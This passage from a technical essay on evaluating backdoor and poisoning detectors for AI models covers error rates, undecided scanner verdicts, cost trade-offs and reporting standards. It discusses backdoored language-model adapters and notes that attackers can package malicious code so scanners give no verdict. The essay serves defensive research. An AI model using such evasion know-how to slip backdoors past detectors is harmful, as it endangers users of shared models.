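To catch all the poison from the Trojan attack in a dataset of about 3.3 million pairs, CLIPScore would have to delete more than a million clean pairs, compared with about 180,000 for DAO. CLIPScore has an excellent ROC-AUC because it ranks most poisoned pairs very high, but it ranks a few of them among the clean ones. CASCADE, the new filter, averaged a 5.8% FPR at 100% TPR over nine attacks.

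This figure is useful to someone who cannot accept any misses and wants to know how many false alarms to expect as a result. But it depends entirely on the poisoned example with the lowest score, so one odd example can change it greatly. It also tends to rise as the evaluator tests more poisoned examples. Setting the threshold this way in actual use would require already knowing which examples are poisoned.

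A detector may also not need to catch every poisoned example. In a test with WaNet, CASCADE caught 98.3% of the poison at its own threshold, which would leave roughly 300 poisoned pairs in the dataset. After filtering out the same attack, Chen and colleagues trained a model that had an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators can report the FPR at TPRs of 95%, 99% and 100%, with the results of retraining at each, to avoid relying on one extreme point.

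### A million requests a day

When a detector checks live inputs, each error again does its own harm, but a busy service makes errors constantly. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, almost all of them clean. An FPR of 1% then causes about 10,000 wrongful refusals a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take staff 167 hours, the daily work of about 21 people. A customer who sends 20 requests a day would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal that day, if errors are independent.

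*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for the adapters that developers download to specialise a language model. Before use, the detector runs 40 clean prompts through the adapter and selects the 5% of its attachment points where activity is steadiest. It then rejects any prompt that causes an unusually large and concentrated spike at those points.

Tests on 75 backdoored adapters gave an attack rejection rate (the TPR) of 98.49% and a benign pass rate (1 minus the FPR) of 96.59%, each measured on 12,475 prompts. The paper calls the error rate on clean inputs small, but an FPR of 3.41% would mean about 34,100 wrongful refusals per million clean requests.

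Obidov and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the 99.9th percentile of clean scores, assuming a normal distribution, which should have produced far fewer refusals, about 1,000 per million. The forty prompts used to set it were too few to show where the top 0.1% of scores begins, and they came from a general collection of instructions that may not resemble the test prompts. The benign pass rate also varied between models and tasks, from 92.7% to 99.8%, or 73,000 to 2,000 refusals per million.

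An operator should therefore measure the FPR on its own traffic. This is much easier than measuring it for a detector that scans whole models, because clean requests are plentiful and don't have to be trained. To show with 95% confidence that a detector would wrongly refuse at most 100 requests per million, the operator would need about 30,000 clean requests with no false alarms. That is more than twice as many as in the LoRAScan test, but the service in this example receives them in under an hour.

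Accepting more misses may be worthwhile if it greatly reduces refusals. A version of LoRAScan that monitors every attachment point had a lower attack rejection rate, 81.24%, but a higher benign pass rate, 97.73%. If 100 of the day's million requests contained a trigger, this version would miss about 17 more of them but refuse about 11,400 fewer clean requests. The standard version is then better only if a miss does more than about 660 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A miss could easily do that much harm if the backdoor writes malicious code, but might not if it inserts advertisements.

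The operator can also make each false alarm less harmful. LoRAScan is designed for cases where the main model is trustworthy and only the adapter is suspect, so the service could answer flagged requests with the main model alone. A customer whose request was wrongly flagged would then get a less specialised answer instead of a refusal.

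## What published evaluations omit and what a usable report contains

LoRAScan's developers published both of its error rates and the size of their test, which made it possible to weigh its misses against its wrongful refusals. Many papers on backdoor defences omit figures needed for this calculation.

### What 183 papers report

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) recorded what 183 papers on backdoor defences measured. Nearly all appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences on AI or computer security.

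| Share of papers that | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Report the attack success rate | about 65% | about 80% |
| Report accuracy on ordinary inputs | about 48% | about 39% |
| Consider an attacker who adapts to the defence | about 55% | about 67% |

Only about 5% of the papers reported a run time. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. More have done so in recent years, though often vaguely.

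The survey covers both detectors and methods that remove backdoors, so a missing measurement is not always a fault. A paper about a scanner doesn't need to report the attack success rate afterwards, because scanning doesn't change the model. For a removal method, which changes the model, leaving out the model's accuracy afterwards is a serious omission. Run time and behaviour on clean models matter for both, and for a detector the latter means the false positive rate.

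About 58% of the surveyed papers considered adaptive attackers (attackers who know about the defence), although the survey's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against them. That count doesn't show how hard the simulated attackers tried.

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. One result shows how reporting only the attack success rate can mislead. With 1% of the CIFAR-100 dataset poisoned, a defence called AIBD cut the attack success rate to 0.1%, but the resulting models classified only 2.9% of ordinary images correctly. With no poisoned data, accuracy after AIBD was 3.6%, against 82.4% after BadExpert, another of the defences.

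These figures probably understate what some defences can do, because Abad and colleagues used each one's default settings on every dataset. Metasift left models with only 12.6% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, but on the much larger ImageNet-1K it was the only defence that stopped the attacks and kept the models useful. A user who runs a downloaded defence unchanged would face the same uncertainty about how well it will work.

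Some experiments produced no result, and a confusion matrix has no place to record that. Several defences ran out of time or memory on ImageNet-1K, and the Unicorn detector couldn't process greyscale images without modification.

### When a detector gives no verdict

The best data on undecided results come from scanners that look for malicious code in model files rather than learned backdoors, but undecided results are counted the same way for both. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three of these scanners on synthetic files in *Beyond F1*. They grouped the files into families so that renamed copies counted only once, and had labels for 135 families, 70 malicious and 65 benign.

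| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Undecided, malicious | Undecided, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 48 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

ModelScan returned verdicts on only 67 of the 135 families, with perfect precision and recall on those. ModelAudit returned verdicts on all 135 and flagged every malicious family, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. If only families with a verdict are counted, ModelScan's F1 score is 1 and ModelAudit's is 0.70.

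Lan and colleagues allowed ModelScan 60 seconds per file, and 95% of its runs finished within about 16 seconds, so the time limit probably doesn't explain its failures.

The person who runs the scanner still has to decide what to do with undecided files. If they reject them, ModelScan has no misses and 20 false alarms, which is better than ModelAudit's no misses and 60 false alarms. If they let them through, ModelScan has 48 misses and no false alarms. The table applies these rates to 10,000 files, 1% of them malicious, with costs in units of one false alarm.

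| | Misses (of 70) | False alarms (of 65) | Cost at k = 20 | Cost at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, undecided rejected | 0 | 20 | 3,046 | 3,046 |
| ModelScan, undecided passed | 48 | 0 | 1,371 | 6,857 |
| ModelAudit | 0 | 60 | 9,138 | 9,138 |
| Fickling, undecided rejected | 0 | 65 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Fickling, undecided passed | 10 | 50 | 7,901 | 9,044 |
| No scanner, everything passed | 70 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

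Fickling flagged every family it could decide, so rejecting its undecided files as well means rejecting everything.

For ModelScan, the two ways of handling undecided files cost the same when

k = (0.99 × 20/65) / (0.01 × 48/70) ≈ 44.

Rejecting undecided files has a lower expected cost than passing them only above that value. The probability that an undecided file is malicious leads to the same answer. ModelScan failed on 69% of the malicious families but only 31% of the benign ones, so a failure raises that probability from 1% to 2.2%, which equals the flagging threshold, 1/(1 + k), when k = 44.

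Lan and colleagues found that ModelAudit flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan left undecided, but also all 20 undecided benign families. In this test, using ModelAudit as a second scanner for the undecided files gave the same result as rejecting them all.

The value of 44 depends heavily on the test files. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested ModelScan on 959 benign models, all real, and 92 malicious ones. It decided 833 of the 1,051. On those, it had a false positive rate of 4.9% and missed 8.4% of the malicious files. These rates, together with the F1 score, imply the following counts:

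| ModelScan in the test by Qin and colleagues | Flagged | Passed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious models (92) | 76 | 7 | 9 |
| Benign models (959) | 37 | 713 | 209 |

Passing the undecided files raises the miss rate from 8.4% to 17.4%, while rejecting them raises the false positive rate from 4.9% to 25.7%. At 1% prevalence, the choice now changes at a k of about 220, five times as high as before, because in this test ModelScan failed more often on benign files than on malicious ones. A single coverage figure, such as 79.3%, wouldn't show this difference, so the evaluator has to count undecided cases separately for each class.

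A scanner with a weakness can also get a perfect score when undecided cases are left out. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, had a 0% miss rate in the same test, but the published rates imply that it gave no verdict on eight of the 92 malicious files. The test included attacks that package malicious code in places the machine-learning framework reads but a scanner may not check. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling gave no verdict on any of these attacks.

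An attacker who knows that undecided files get through has good reason to use such packaging. If every attacker did, scanning would catch no attacks and still raise false alarms, making it worse than no scanner. The figure of 220 therefore holds only if attackers don't aim for undecided results. A repository that expects targeted attacks should reject or examine undecided files at a lower k.

A better scanner can avoid much of the problem. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, opens files the way the framework would, traces risky operations and has a language model judge their purpose. It reached a verdict on all 1,051 files, caught every malicious one and averaged about seven false alarms over three runs. Its developers had discovered some of the test's attacks while designing it, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

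Competitions for backdoor detectors need a rule for missing results too. According to NIST's *Submission* page for the TrojAI leaderboard, a model without an output, perhaps because the detector ran out of compute time, was assigned a probability of 0.5. This gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693, the same as if the detector had reported 0.5 itself.

The rule would work less well with ROC-AUC, which TrojAI later adopted as its main metric. Suppose a detector scores all clean models below 0.1 and all backdoored ones between 0.2 and 0.4. If it produced no output for one clean model, that model would get 0.5 and rank above every backdoored model. If the detector's scores instead ran from 0.6 to 0.9, the same model would rank below all the others. The AUC would then depend on the scale of the scores, which normally doesn't affect it.

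### Run time as a cost

Error rates also don't measure run time, which is hard to compare between papers and useful only with a description of the machine. In the test by Lan and colleagues, ModelScan's median time was 14.3 seconds per file, compared with 0.96 for ModelAudit and 0.06 for Fickling. Qin and colleagues measured an average of 0.16 seconds for ModelScan, almost 90 times faster. The files differed, and the computers may have too, but Lan and colleagues didn't record their hardware.

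For file scanners, the expense is tiny. Even at 14.3 seconds each, 10,000 files take one computer about 40 hours. Methods that search for triggers can take far longer. As an illustration, suppose detector B needs ten hours per model on a processor that costs $2 an hour, while detector A needs almost nothing. B then costs an extra $20 per model. This is small beside the $960 that a false alarm costs in the repository example, but the repository pays it for every model, clean or not. For 10,000 models it comes to $200,000, or as much as 208 false alarms. A and B now cost the same when

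20k = 891 + 208,

so the tie moves from a k of 44.6 to about 55.

Delay can matter more than money. The same scan needs 100,000 hours of processing, or about six weeks on 100 processors. If the repository's operators can't wait that long, they can't use detector B, whatever the value of k.

In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, some defences ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones, and others ran slower. Evaluators should report the time on clean models separately, because most models a user scans will be clean. They should also report the time limit and how many runs exceeded it. The survey's 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each, and that average excludes the runs that timed out.

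### A reporting form

Medicine has long had a standard list of what to report about a diagnostic test. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, published the current version. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summaries of such research, notes that its 30 items include the test's intended use, the cutoff for a positive result, the handling of missing data and confidence intervals. Backdoor detectors need a similar list, with additions for attackers and costs:

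| Line | What to report | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and action | What the detector judges and what happens to flagged items | Applying results to a use where errors have different costs |
| Label definition | What counts as backdoored and as clean, including weak backdoors and accidental shortcuts | Mistaking a disagreement about labels for a detector's error |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to set it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before the test | Error rates that a new user can't reproduce |
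| Four counts for each attack | Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, with the number of distinct clean items | An average that hides an attack the detector nearly always misses |
| Undecided cases | Separate counts for backdoored and clean items, and what the user should do with them | A perfect score on the easy half of the test |
| Intervals | 95% bounds on the true and false positive rates | Reading no false alarms in 13 models as a rate of zero |
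| Expected cost | The cost over a plausible range of k and prevalence | A ranking that depends on costs nobody has stated |
| Trivial policies | The cost of passing everything and of rejecting everything | Adopting a detector that is worse than none |
| Run time | Time per clean item, hardware and time limit | Choosing a detector the user can't afford to run |

A filter for training data needs one more line, with the attack success rate and accuracy after retraining, including a run on unpoisoned data.

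Whether a warning is a false alarm can depend on how the evaluation defines "malicious". ModelAudit's 60 false alarms were warnings about benign files that used constructs capable of running code. Lan and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if someone had built it to do harm. For a company that bans all such constructs, the same warnings might be correct.

The four counts also let readers catch mistakes. Qin and colleagues give DITTO's F1 score as 0.966 in most places but as 0.996 in one. DITTO had 92 hits, no misses and about seven false alarms, so its F1 score must be close to the lower figure.

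Here is the form for the repository's two detectors. The example gives only error rates, so the counts are projections for 10,000 models, 1% of them backdoored.

| Line | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and action | Release an uploaded model or have staff re-examine it | Same |
| Label definition | Unknown | Unknown |
| Threshold | Unknown | Unknown |
| Four counts | 70 hits, 30 misses, 99 false alarms, 9,801 correct passes | 90 hits, 10 misses, 990 false alarms, 8,910 correct passes |
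| Counts for each attack | Unknown | Unknown |
| Undecided cases | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intervals | Unknown | Unknown |
| Expected cost, 1% backdoored | 699 at k = 20; 15,099 at k = 500 | 1,190 at k = 20; 5,990 at k = 500 |
| Expected cost, 0.1% backdoored | 160 at k = 20; 1,600 at k = 500 | 1,019 at k = 20; 1,499 at k = 500 |
| Passing everything, 1% backdoored | 2,000 at k = 20; 50,000 at k = 500 | Same |
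| Passing everything, 0.1% backdoored | 200 at k = 20; 5,000 at k = 500 | Same |
| Rejecting everything | 9,900 at 1% backdoored; 9,990 at 0.1% | Same |
| Run time | Unknown | Unknown |

The completed lines alone are enough to rule out some choices. For example, at 0.1% prevalence and k = 20, using detector B costs five times as much as passing everything.

The unknown entries could change the choice elsewhere. If the error rates came from a test on 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, A's single false alarm would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 4.7%. At 4.7%, the repository would get about 460 false alarms from A instead of 99, and the value of k at which A and B tie at 1% prevalence would fall from 44.6 to about 26. If A gave no verdict on a further 9% of clean models and the repository sent them to staff, A would cause as many needless reviews as B. With 70% recall, A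 could be catching most backdoors of every kind, or all those from seven attacks and none from three others.

Publishing a form doesn't ensure that researchers will complete it. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 papers on diagnostic tests published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. All but one named a measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. Fewer than 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% gave the table of test results against true status, from which a reader could recalculate measures such as sensitivity and specificity. These two omissions are also among the most damaging in evaluations of backdoor detectors. Reporting in medicine has improved since the first STARD list appeared in 2003, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. Conferences on backdoor detection could ask for both the explanation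 and the table at submission, when the evaluator still has the data at hand.

### One number for a leaderboard

Competitions need a single number to rank entries, because a leaderboard can't be sorted by a nine-line form. Fixing that number in advance tells teams what to aim for and prevents them from picking whichever measure makes their results look best. But the need for a ranking doesn't justify publishing only that number.

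TrojAI's leaderboard published more. NIST's *Results* page lists a confidence interval for cross-entropy, the Brier score, ROC-AUC, run time and any errors in running the detector. NIST also warns there that the scores apply only to the dataset used and don't indicate a detector's general quality. For each submission, NIST computed a confusion matrix at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and sent the results to the team that submitted it. With those counts, any reader could calculate the expected cost for their own k and prevalence. Publishing them during a round might help teams tune their detectors to the hidden models, but the organisers could release them after the round closes.

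The choice of metric still matters, because it determines which trade-offs the ranking hides. TrojAI ranked methods for repairing backdoored models by what Reese and colleagues call fidelity, the proportional fall in attack success rate multiplied by the share of accuracy that the model keeps. Two methods that few users would consider equally good can get the same fidelity score. A method that removes the backdoor completely but destroys 40% of the model's accuracy scores 0.6, and so does one that preserves all the accuracy but leaves the attack working 40% as often as before.

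The normalized cost used in NIST's speaker-recognition tests is a better measure for ranking detectors than ROC-AUC. It is the detector's expected cost divided by that of flagging every model or passing every model, whichever is lower. Each team should declare in advance whether its undecided cases count as flags or passes, so that it can't improve its score by skipping difficult models.

The ranking can change with the organisers' choice of k. At 1% prevalence and k = 5, detector A scores 0.50 and B scores 2.08. At k = 100, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.20. If the organisers can't agree on one k, they can publish a ranking for each value. They can also keep ROC-AUC in another column for researchers who want to know how well a detector's scores separate the classes.

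Abad and colleagues want researchers to maintain a public list of baseline results, partly because repeating every comparison takes so much computing. If that list included the counts at each threshold for every attack, users with very different values of k could choose a detector from it without rerunning the experiments.
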